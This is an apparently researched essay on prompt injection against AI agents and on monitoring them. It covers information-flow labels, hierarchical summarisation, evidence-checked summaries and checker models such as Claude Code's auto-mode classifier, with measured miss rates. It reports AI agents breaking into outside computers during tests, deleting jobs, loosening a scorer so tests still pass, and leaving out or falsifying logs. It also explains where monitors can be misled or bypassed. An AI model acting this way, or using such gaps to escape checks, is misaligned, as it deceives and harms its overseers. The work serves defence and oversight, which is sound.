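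This saves effort, but a mistaken endorsement covers all ten calls. Prudentia also relabels the endorsed text as trusted, so a summary the agent writes from it would no longer carry a warning. A system that reports to a supervisor should therefore store permission to act on a text separately from the record of who wrote it.

### Applying the labels to what the supervisor reads

By default, FIDES checks its policy only before tool calls, so it does not protect people who read the agent's replies. Costa and colleagues treat those replies as inconsequential, but they add that a designer can move the check earlier so that it applies to every action the agent proposes, including its final reply. This change is small because the reply already has a label. The designer then has to decide what should happen to a reply, summary or explanation labelled U.

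The strictest rule is to block all text that comes from an outsider, directly or through a model, from the agent's report. Costa and colleagues warn that this could make the agent much less useful. It would be absurd for bug triage, since every summary of a stranger's bug report depends on the stranger's text. Blocking makes more sense for an approval prompt, where fixed code can report the tool call and the supervisor can do without the model's account of it.

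A milder rule is to show the text and mark its origin. One of AgentDojo's attacks makes a travel assistant tell the user that a certain place is "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". FIDES doesn't stop this, because the attack changes no tool call and leaks no secret. But the recommendation keeps its untrusted label, which an interface could display beside it.

Marking is only informative if some text stays unmarked or the marks differ, so one model shouldn't read all thirty reports for the evening summary together. Instead, the program can start a new quarantined conversation for each report, and ordinary code can assemble the thirty answers into a list. Each line carries the name of one reporter, and whoever wrote report 412 can't influence the line about report 413. Garby and colleagues built this kind of separation into their language. One command copies the conversation for a single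 task and discards the copy afterwards, and another clears the conversation. But because no model compares the reports, the supervisor may not learn that five of them describe the same fault.

A designer can also admit only structured output, and let fixed code turn the answers into a report. The two milder rules combine well:

```
REPORT 412    author outside the project
  Security problem: no     Severity: minor     Category: build
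  A model chose these three values after reading only report 412.
  Model's summary, which report 412 could have influenced:   [show]
```

The supervisor can scan thirty such entries quickly and open the few that matter. The stranger can still get a false rating of "minor" into the entry, but the maintainer can see where the rating came from. This doesn't guarantee that a person will use the information well, and text of known origin can still mislead without breaking any rule about where data may go.

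FIDES shows the start of such an interface in one of its worked examples. A user asks the agent to check a hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. The quarantined model summarises the reviews and answers the yes/no question about the rating. The main model reads only the yes/no answer, books the room and writes a reply. Because the summary is untrusted, the reply contains a variable name in its place. Costa and colleagues note that the program could insert the summary before showing the reply, if the designer accepts untrusted text there, and the main model would still not have read the summary.

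Labels also affect whether a supervisor gets an approval prompt. In Prudentia the policy engine, not the model, determines whether a call needs approval, so an injected instruction can't make the agent skip the prompt. Kolluri and colleagues recognise that an attacker might instead influence what the prompt shows. They suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, but leave the design to future work.

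### The cost in unfinished tasks

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kodathala and colleagues used for their approval prompts. It has 97 ordinary tasks covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024 that are now far behind the best.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, so the guarantee comes from the policy rather than the hiding. After inspection, the researchers excluded some cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks, partly because some had changed only the text of a reply, as in the travel recommendation. The count of zero therefore covers the agent's actions, but the excluded cases are among the most relevant to someone who relies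 on its reports.

The checks also stopped legitimate work. With GPT-4o, the basic agent finished an average of 84% of tasks across the four groups without checks and 42% with them. FIDES finished 50% with checks, and 61% when it used o1 instead. Some failures were model errors, such as mixing up variable names. Others followed from the policy, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is designed to prevent. These tests ran FIDES without structured output, so they don't show how well the yes/no and multiple-choice answers work.

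Later measurements show that better models alone don't remove the drawback. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested four recent models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5) on the 21 Slack tasks. Their system, ELBA, has the agent write programs in Haskell and reuses an existing Haskell library for labels. Garby and colleagues tested their agent, Randori, on the 16 banking tasks. Both teams also ran CaMeL for comparison.

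| System | Models | Tasks | Finished with checks | Finished without checks | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | All four groups | 50% | 61% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES | o1 | All four groups | 61% | 78% | Costa and colleagues |
| ELBA | Four models of 2026 | Slack | 38–48% | 67–86% | Zhou and colleagues |
| CaMeL | The same four | Slack | 19–29% | 62–81% | Zhou and colleagues |
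| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Banking | 38% | 67% | Garby and colleagues |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | Banking | 75% | Checks always on | Garby and colleagues |

The rows differ in their policies and tasks, so the useful comparison is between the two percentages in each row. ELBA and CaMeL finished far fewer tasks with the checks on, even with models much stronger than GPT-4o, and a better model still can't finish a task that the policy forbids.

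Randori is the exception, and part of its score comes from endorsement. Its model writes a plan before reading any outside data, and the plan can endorse particular values in advance. Without this option, the share of tasks finished fell from 75% to 63% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, so endorsement weakened security little in this test. But with only 16 tasks, run three times each, the completion rates have margins of error of around 20 percentage points.

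Zhou and colleagues also found that the recent models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's attacks without any policy checks. Against these attacks, the labels added no protection and reduced the number of finished tasks by about half. The researchers then simulated a worst case in which the model obeys every injected instruction it reads. Between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded without checks, depending on the model, and none of 2,940 succeeded with them. The argument for labels therefore depends on how likely someone is to find an attack that works on current models. A company that expects someone to find one eventually has reason to accept the loss of finished tasks, at least for its most dangerous tools.

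The loss is smaller when the agent takes the rules into account as it plans. Prudentia gives its model each tool's policy and requires it to justify reading untrusted text before doing so. With GPT-5, Prudentia finished 73% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a human anything, compared with 57% for FIDES and 35% for a basic agent that asks before every consequential action. Over all the tasks they finished, Prudentia needed about 7 human decisions, FIDES 41 and the basic agent 52. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed about three times as many decisions as FIDES, so the method depends on a capable model.

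With fewer prompts, a supervisor could give more attention to each one. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this. They ran the agents without attacks and assumed that the human would approve every legitimate request. All these losses come from refusing actions. Marking a summary as untrusted doesn't block any action, so it need not reduce the number of tasks the agents finish, though it does take up some of the reader's attention.

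### The releases of 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents. FIDES is the system behind Microsoft's bug-report example. By default, it hides untrusted results in variables and sends questions about them to a quarantined model. Developers can turn off the hiding and rely on the policy checks alone. The framework also logs the labels and the policy decision for every call, so an auditor can see what the agent had read before each action.

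Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second release, in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The feature is off by default. When it is on, the program keeps one label for the whole conversation, updates it after every tool result and checks it before certain calls. GitHub's server, which gives agents access to code and bug reports, can now supply the labels.

When a policy blocks a call, Copilot CLI can ask the user instead of refusing, as Agent Framework does with a prompt that names the tool and the label. Microsoft's example rule for a chat tool compares a channel's members with the people allowed to read the message. If a member isn't allowed to read it, the rule asks the user with a fixed sentence that includes that member's identifier. Ordinary code fills in this sentence like a template.

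Both releases have gaps that matter for reporting. Agent Framework treats a tool without labels as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that fetches email, every stranger's email becomes trusted text, and a report based on it would carry no warning. Microsoft is considering the opposite default. For existing tools, its researchers suggest that code could label cautiously, marking anything from the open internet as untrusted.

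GitHub labels everything from a public repository, the place where a project keeps its files, as untrusted and everything from a private one as trusted. In an open-source project, the label therefore can't distinguish a stranger's bug report from a file that the maintainers wrote. In a private project, a customer's complaint counts as trusted if an employee pastes it into a bug report. Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's server and doesn't yet support other servers.

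Labels also spread. If the main model reads one untrusted bug report directly, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report. An agent that sorts thirty reports in one run can therefore trigger an approval prompt for every restricted action after the first report. This makes the coarse approvals even less useful, because by the thirtieth report the maintainer can no longer tell from the label "untrusted" whose text could have led to the call.

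## The case for model-written reports that are made harder to mislead

Templates and labels give a supervisor accurate records, but someone still has to read and interpret them. People who want to keep a model in the reporting path accept that an outsider's text may influence it. They argue that a model can read far more than people can, notice harm spread over many steps, and report problems nobody wrote a rule for. They also argue that engineers can make it harder to mislead.

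### More records than people can read

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. To check for other cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would have taken about 77 working years.

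Ordinary code can do part of this work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists what code can extract without a language model, such as message counts, particular phrases and standard errors like "permission denied". But someone has to know in advance what to count or search for.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that such a search would probably miss. A coding agent is supposed to write a program that scores answers by exact match, but its program also accepts answers with a similar meaning. This changes what the score measures, although every existing test still passes. A template would accurately report that the agent edited a file and the tests passed. To see the problem, a reader has to compare the code with the task's requirements, and nobody would have written a rule for this change.

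Some harm is visible only when many records are viewed together, because no single record is suspicious. For example, an agent that clicks a button on a website thousands of times may be defrauding an advertiser, though one click could be a test of the site.

### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

The click-fraud example comes from *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025), which describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and has fixed headings, including what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.

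Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can summarise them together, usually grouped by user. This second summary describes the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a harm tier, which determines whether a person looks at the case. If the reviewer agrees that the summary suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

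The instructions describe known harms, and the model must also flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions didn't cover. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the team had found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. The comparison included internal attempts to misuse the system as well as real use, but Sumers and colleagues give no separate figure for text written to mislead the summariser. They keep the summariser's exact prompt secret to make such attacks harder, since the people it monitors write much of its input.

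### Alerts, evaluations and internal agents in 2026

Anthropic's security team sorts its alerts with a model-based system called CLUE (Anthropic, 2026). Before an analyst sees an alert, CLUE searches chat messages, documents and code for background, then gives a verdict and a confidence score. Over 30 days it made about 27,000 tool calls, and the team estimates that the same work would have taken people 1,870 hours. The team says it previously had no time to examine low-confidence signals.

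False alarms fell from about a third of alerts to 7%. That figure doesn't show how many real threats the model dismissed, and the team says it is still learning to measure accuracy. The team also debated whether to prescribe each step of an investigation. When the model chose its own steps, it sometimes found relevant information that the team would have missed.

Google sells a similar agent, which gives a verdict and a written explanation for each alert. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that it has investigated more than 5 million alerts and takes 60 seconds to do an analysis that typically takes a person 30 minutes. Researchers who evaluate agents use models in the same way. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on standard tasks, they had GPT-5 examine 2,184 transcripts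 for particular behaviours, then calculated success rates for runs with and without those behaviours.

Laboratories also monitor the agents their own staff use. At Anthropic, a model reviews 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, according to a summary of the company's figures on the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers. People therefore see almost none of what the monitors read, and if a monitor were misled into passing a session as harmless, usually no one would check its decision.

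Human reviewers can also make the wrong final decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains its models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### What each protection assumes

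The simplest protection is to mark outsiders' text in the reporter's prompt. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests this for models that help security staff read logs. Code wraps each log field in tags that give its name, and the model's instructions state that the contents are untrusted data. This assumes the model relies on the tags, but Ye and colleagues found that models can identify a speaker more by style than by markers. The code also has to encode any characters in the field that could be mistaken for a tag. A model that ignores instructions in the field may still accept a false statement there as true.

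Scrubbing removes suspicious text before the model reads it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a program replaces phrases typical of injections with the word "[FILTERED]". The designer has to list those phrases in advance, but a stranger can mislead the model without using any of them, for example by writing that a serious fault is minor. Scrubbing can also damage honest reports. If a user reports that the project's own chatbot is vulnerable to prompt injection, the filter may delete the evidence, so the original has to stay in the log.

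A scanner replaces the list of phrases with a classifier, a model trained to recognise injections. It reads each tool result before the reporter does, and the program can then remove a passage, withhold the whole result or attach a warning. Gemini's warnings about suspicious content suggest that Google uses something similar. A scanner can recognise wording that no list contains, but only if hostile text differs from ordinary text in some way the classifier can learn. Instructions aimed at the reporter often do differ, but a lie about the cause of a failed build looks like any other bug report. Designers also have to set a threshold, and a stricter one blocks more harmless text.

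Developers can instead train the reporter, as Google does with Gemini. They show it many documents with planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This method depends on future attacks resembling those in training closely enough for the model to resist them too. Recent models resisted every AgentDojo attack in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but AgentDojo mainly measures what agents do, and a model that refuses every planted instruction can still repeat a false claim. Training also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist planted instructions. In its documentation for the Claude 4 models of 2025, Anthropic still advised developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions because of prompt injection.

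Restricting the reporting model to structured output limits what a successful attack can achieve, as it does for a quarantined model. In the strictest setting of *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the model can only label a log entry benign, suspicious or malicious, and code replaces its advice with one of three prewritten sentences. But the designer has to foresee every answer a supervisor might need, which removes much of the reason for using a model.

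Finally, engineers can have several models, or several runs of one model, summarise the same events and send any disagreement to a person. CLUE's developers are trying something similar by running different investigations in parallel and comparing the results. Their aim is to find more evidence, and they regard differences between runs as useful. Comparing summaries protects against misleading text only if they fail in different ways. If the models all rely on the same bug report, they may all give the same false account. Comparison works better when the models use different evidence, for instance when one reads the bug report and another reads only the build's output and the agent's tool calls.

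### Summaries that cite their evidence

None of these methods checks whether a finished report is correct. An evidence-linked summary makes part of that check possible, because the model must attach each claim to a specific record, which ordinary code then looks up.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, used a prompt that told a model to support every finding with an exact quotation from the logs and to omit any finding without one. But asking for quotations is not enough, because models sometimes invent them. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three models answered questions about agents' records and cited the passages they relied on. For 4%, 7% and 15% of the three models' citations, the quoted passage wasn't in the material. A program can find every invented quotation by searching the material for the quoted text.

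*Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) specifies such a check. Each claim gives the start and end position of its evidence in a stored document. Code rereads that passage, compares its SHA-256 digest with the one recorded earlier and, if the claim includes a quotation, checks that the quotation matches the passage exactly. Checking that the passage supports the claim is harder. One method compares the two as sets of words, ignoring capitals and repetitions. This is easy to reproduce, but it can miss a contradiction, because "the fault is serious" and "the fault is not serious" differ by only one word.

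Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, give the harder cases to a model. Their system, SAURON, grades an agent's work against a list of requirements. An investigating model searches the agent's records and the files it left behind, and submits each finding as a triple:

a = (x, t, ℓ)

Here x is the claim, t the type of evidence and ℓ its location. Code retrieves whatever is at ℓ and rejects the claim if nothing is there. If the claim is exact, such as a stored amount of $20,000, code compares the claimed value with the retrieved one. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it. The investigator can revise a rejected claim, and the system keeps both accepted and rejected claims for auditors.

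In one example, an agent asked to update a household's spending report replied only "Done—report updated". The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved listed $1,832.48. SAURON compared the two figures and marked the requirement as unmet.

Sanayei and colleagues tested the system on 637 pairs of agent runs, one with a planted fault and one without. It caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two competing systems did worse even when they received the full records, so access to the evidence doesn't fully explain the improvement. On a separate set of 100 long tasks, grading cost about $3 per task. The planted faults simulated failures and cheating by the agent, so these results don't show how well the system resists text that a stranger writes to influence the verifier.

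### The triage agent's summary, checked

Suppose the triage agent handles report 412, whose author has asked for a change to the build settings. The agent's program keeps four records, and a model drafts a summary with four claims:

An agent's records show four actions. It read report 412, in which someone outside the project had written "the package source is out of date" (r1). It ran the build and got the message "package not found" (r2). It then edited `build/settings.yml` to set `package_source` to `"mirror.example.net"` (r3) and labeled report 412 "routine" (r4).

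DRAFT CLAIMS                               EVIDENCE               RESULT
  1  The build fails.                      r2 "package not found" found
  2  The package source is out of date.    r1 "out of date"       found, outsider's words
  3  A maintainer confirmed the cause.     r5 "confirmed"         no such record
  4  The agent labelled the report routine. r4 "routine"          found
```

Code deletes the third claim because record r5 doesn't exist, no matter how convincing the sentence is or whether the stranger's text led the model to write it.

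The second claim passes, although the quotation shows only that someone wrote those words. Because code can look up who wrote r1, it can change the line to "The reporter claims that the package source is out of date". Otherwise, a checked quotation could make a stranger's claim look more reliable than before. Models are poor at making this distinction themselves. The three models that Dai and colleagues tested overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

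No claim mentions r3, so the maintainer doesn't learn that the agent now fetches packages from a new address, even though every remaining line has passed the check. The program checks only what the model included, so it doesn't detect when an outsider has gotten the model to leave something out.

A partial answer is to decide in advance what the report must cover. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* measures this separately, as the share of required claims that have at least one supporting passage:

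coverage = required claims with support ÷ all required claims

If the designer requires a claim for every tool call that changed something, r3 and r4 both need one. The draft covers only r4, so its coverage is 1/2, and code can use a template to add the missing claim about the r3 edit. As a similar safeguard, SAURON counts any requirement still undecided when its budget runs out as unmet.

But a list of tool calls can't show that the summary left out something in the bug report. If the reporter also mentioned lost data and the summary didn't, coverage would still be complete unless the designer had foreseen the need to require an answer about lost data.

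The records may also be incomplete. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left out tool calls the model requested in 19 of 28 runs, without any attack. They also made another agent's software falsify its own log in 28 runs, and the log's hash chain verified every time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that signatures can't reveal an omitted action, because the entries the software did sign still verify. Dai and colleagues propose a second log, kept outside the agent's software, that records what passes between the software and the model. Code that compared the two logs found 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An evidence-linked summary should cite a log of this kind where one exists.

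### The reporter reads what the agent read

The main objection to this approach is that the reporter has to read the same bug report that may already have misled the agent. If both use the same model, the same passage may well mislead both. Adding a model to check the summary helps less than it seems to, because the checker also has to read the passages that support the summary's claims, and a stranger may have written them.

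Anthropic saw a related failure when it tested whether its monitors would have caught its models' break-ins. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning would have missed one of the incidents because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This shows that the text a monitor reads can lead it to accept a false account, although this wasn't prompt injection, since the agent wrote the text itself.

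Supporters reply that they don't rely on any single layer. If a scanner and a reporter each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. But the failures may not be independent, and if the same attacks get past both layers, the combined miss rate is still 10%. A scanner, a code check on quotations and a log from another source fail for different reasons, so they work better together than three models reading the same prompt.

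Fewer failures also don't necessarily mean less harm. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that safeguards and training steadily lower the chance of a failure, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents get more access.

Supporters also reply that the realistic alternative is records nobody reads. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents at work, and most never looked at the agents' reasoning on their own initiative. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) read lists of an agent's steps but missed small errors with large effects. Where no monitor checks the agents' work either, damage may be the first sign of trouble. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic only learned that some unmonitored agents were running on a sensitive computing cluster after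 one of them had deleted a large number of jobs.

This is a good reason to use models to report on millions of transcripts, but a weaker reason to let a model write the approval prompt for a single action.

In the procedure that Sumers and colleagues describe, reviewers open the original interactions only after a summary has raised a concern, so they may never check a session whose summary wrongly makes it look harmless. A supervisor can reduce this risk by having ordinary code pick some sessions at random for people to read, regardless of their summaries. If people read 1% of all sessions, and an attacker misleads the summariser in 100 of them, there is a 63% chance that someone will read at least one of those 100. But an attacker who needs only one session has a 99% chance of escaping the sample.

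## The case for a checking model that sees only the agent's actions

A model has to read a bug report to summarise it, but a checking model can decide whether the agent may take its next action by comparing that action with what the user asked for. Google and Anthropic have both built checking models that don't see the web pages, files or bug reports the agent has read. An outsider can still mislead the agent but has no direct way to get text to the checker. The system interrupts a person only when the checker keeps blocking the agent, or before a few especially sensitive steps.

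### Google's checker in Chrome

In December 2025, Google announced the User Alignment Critic, which checks the actions of Chrome's AI agent. As Parker explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), the agent's planning model has to read web pages to choose its next action, which exposes it to prompt injection. The Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, examines each action after the planning model chooses it. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal.

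Parker acknowledges that the Critic "has less context" but argues that its job is simpler, since it only approves or rejects. It can presumably check that putting a T-shirt in a shopping cart fits a request for one, but probably not whether the shop sold the same shirt for less, because it doesn't see the page.

After a veto, the Critic sends feedback to the planning model, which tries another plan and can return control to the user if it keeps failing. Chrome also asks the user to confirm some steps whatever the Critic decides. Ordinary code triggers a confirmation before the agent opens a listed sensitive site, such as a bank's, and the agent is supposed to pause before it buys something or sends a message. Parker reports no error rates for the Critic, so the evidence for this approach comes mainly from coding agents.

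### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Anthropic introduced auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026 because users were accepting nearly every approval prompt. In this mode, a second language model, called the classifier, allows or blocks the agent's tool calls in the user's place. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes tool results, because outsiders' text enters through them, and everything the agent writes in its own words, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that a project keeps for the agent.

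Suppose a maintainer asks Claude Code to sort the day's bug reports and fix obvious build errors, and the agent handles report 412 as before:

| Part of the session | Does the classifier see it? |
|---|---|
| The maintainer's request | Yes |
| The text of report 412 | No |
| The output of the failed build | No |
| The agent's statement that the package source is out of date | No |
| The edit that sets the package source to "mirror.example.net" | Yes, as part of the history |
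| The command that publishes the edit | Yes, and it needs a verdict |

Auto mode lets the agent make this edit without a check. The agent can read files and change most files inside the project unchecked, on the grounds that a programmer can review and undo such edits later. The classifier can first block the change when the agent tries to publish it. One of its default rules blocks changes that point a package registry at an outside host that doesn't fit the task. The reporter's claim that the package source is outdated can't affect this decision, because the classifier never receives it. But the classifier also can't tell whether the new address came from a stranger or from the project's own documentation.

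### Two stages, then a person

The classifier first answers with a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so the reasoning step is rarely needed.

After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the refusal as a tool result with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. If the agent is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

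Auto mode also has an injection scanner, like those that protect model-written reports. The scanner reads the untrusted text, but it can only add a warning for the agent and can't approve anything. An injection succeeds only if it gets past the scanner, misleads the agent, and leads to a tool call that the classifier rates as safe and in line with the user's request.

OpenAI has a similar checker for Codex, called Auto-review, which, unlike Claude Code's classifier, also reads shortened tool results. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how rarely such a system needs a person. Of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox, a restricted area where it may act freely, and Auto-review examined the other 720. It rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four and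 stopped to ask the user about the other three.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions and how often it let harmful ones through:

| Test set | Error measured | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
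| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only actions that the first stage blocked, so it can turn a block into an approval but never the reverse. It reduces false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also more than doubles the misses on the 52 real cases.

Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", but with only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases come from actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same 52 cases.

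In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history, but the classifier treated such remarks as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

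### What the removed text would add

The classifier did worse on the 52 cases when Anthropic restored the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to present its actions favourably. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the prose and tool results, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The post doesn't give the size of either effect.

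Anthropic accepts, as a drawback of this design, that the classifier can't distinguish an identifier the agent found in a query result from one it made up. For example, the agent might ask to cancel "job abc123" when the user never named that job.

An outside experiment shows how much this can matter. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used a benchmark of vaguely worded tasks, such as deleting old files without saying whose. They recorded 143 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and put them to nine models under a common procedure. They varied what the models could read, and they varied whether the request stated its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files belonging to the user. The models approved these shares of the out-of-scope actions:

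| Request | Tool calls only | With tool results | With the target's owner and status as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally worded | 58% | 62% | 59% |
| With its limits stated | 9% | 2% | 1% |

Tool results made no useful difference when the request didn't state its limits, because information about who owns a file doesn't help a checker that hasn't been told ownership matters. When the limits were explicit, tool results removed most of the remaining misses. The effect was largest for commands that cancel a job by its number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because only an earlier query showed whose job it was. Anthropic's finding that extra text hurts may therefore depend partly on how loosely its users phrase their requests. Yang and colleagues put no injected text into the checkers' input, so their figures show how much detection worsens without tool results, but not how much protection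 removing them gives.

They also tested the checkers that ship with three coding agents. With the original requests, Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35, and Auto-review approved 78 of 84. Auto-review did worst even though it is the only one that reads tool results. However, each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode earlier on the same benchmark, found that 81% of out-of-scope actions went ahead, partly because the classifier never examines edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed something.

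These rates are far above Anthropic's 17% because the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous. A stronger checking model didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's recorded requests to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer any of the second-stage requests and the program blocks an action when it gets no answer. The program also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions, up from 23. Stating the limits worked much better, cutting the three checkers' miss rates from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents themselves received the limits, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

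### Two outside tests in August

When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers, it published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares the classifier with 1,053 human testers and reports two tests by outside organisations.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, misses fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence of a general improvement. Apollo wrote the attacks to find weaknesses,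 so 7% isn't an estimate of misses in ordinary use.

Anthropic achieved this mainly by giving the classifier more context. For instance, before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work itself and gives the classifier the result. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) explains that a checker needs enough detail to decide, but that more text brings more risk of injection, higher cost and poorer attention to a long record. Facts gathered by ordinary code avoid much of this because they are short and outsiders don't choose their wording.

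Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, so attacks could still succeed in a few per cent of new scenarios. Even without a checker, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The result is therefore good evidence that the agents resist prompt injection, but it provides very little evidence about how much the classifier helps.

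The same test is more informative about OpenAI's checker, Auto-review. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19% of attempts succeeded without Auto-review and 6% succeeded with it. OpenAI released a new version shortly afterwards, which could change that figure.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an attacker's code to run in 60% to 80% of small trials against auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. However, Willison notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the model never followed a planted instruction.

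### Untrusted text inside a tool call

Removing tool results doesn't remove everything outsiders wrote, because the agent can copy their words into its next tool call. When the triage agent replies to report 412, its comment is an argument of the call and may quote the reporter. The new package source is an argument too. The program can't strip these arguments, because the classifier has to judge them. Anthropic instructs the classifier to examine the contents of a file that the agent writes and then runs, because those contents could be harmful.

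Typed fields, like those in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, would leave less room for persuasive sentences. The Critic's metadata may have a similar effect, though Parker claims only that web content can't poison the Critic "directly". But shell commands and comments are free text, and coding agents use both constantly. None of the tests above measures how often text in an action's arguments misleads a checker.

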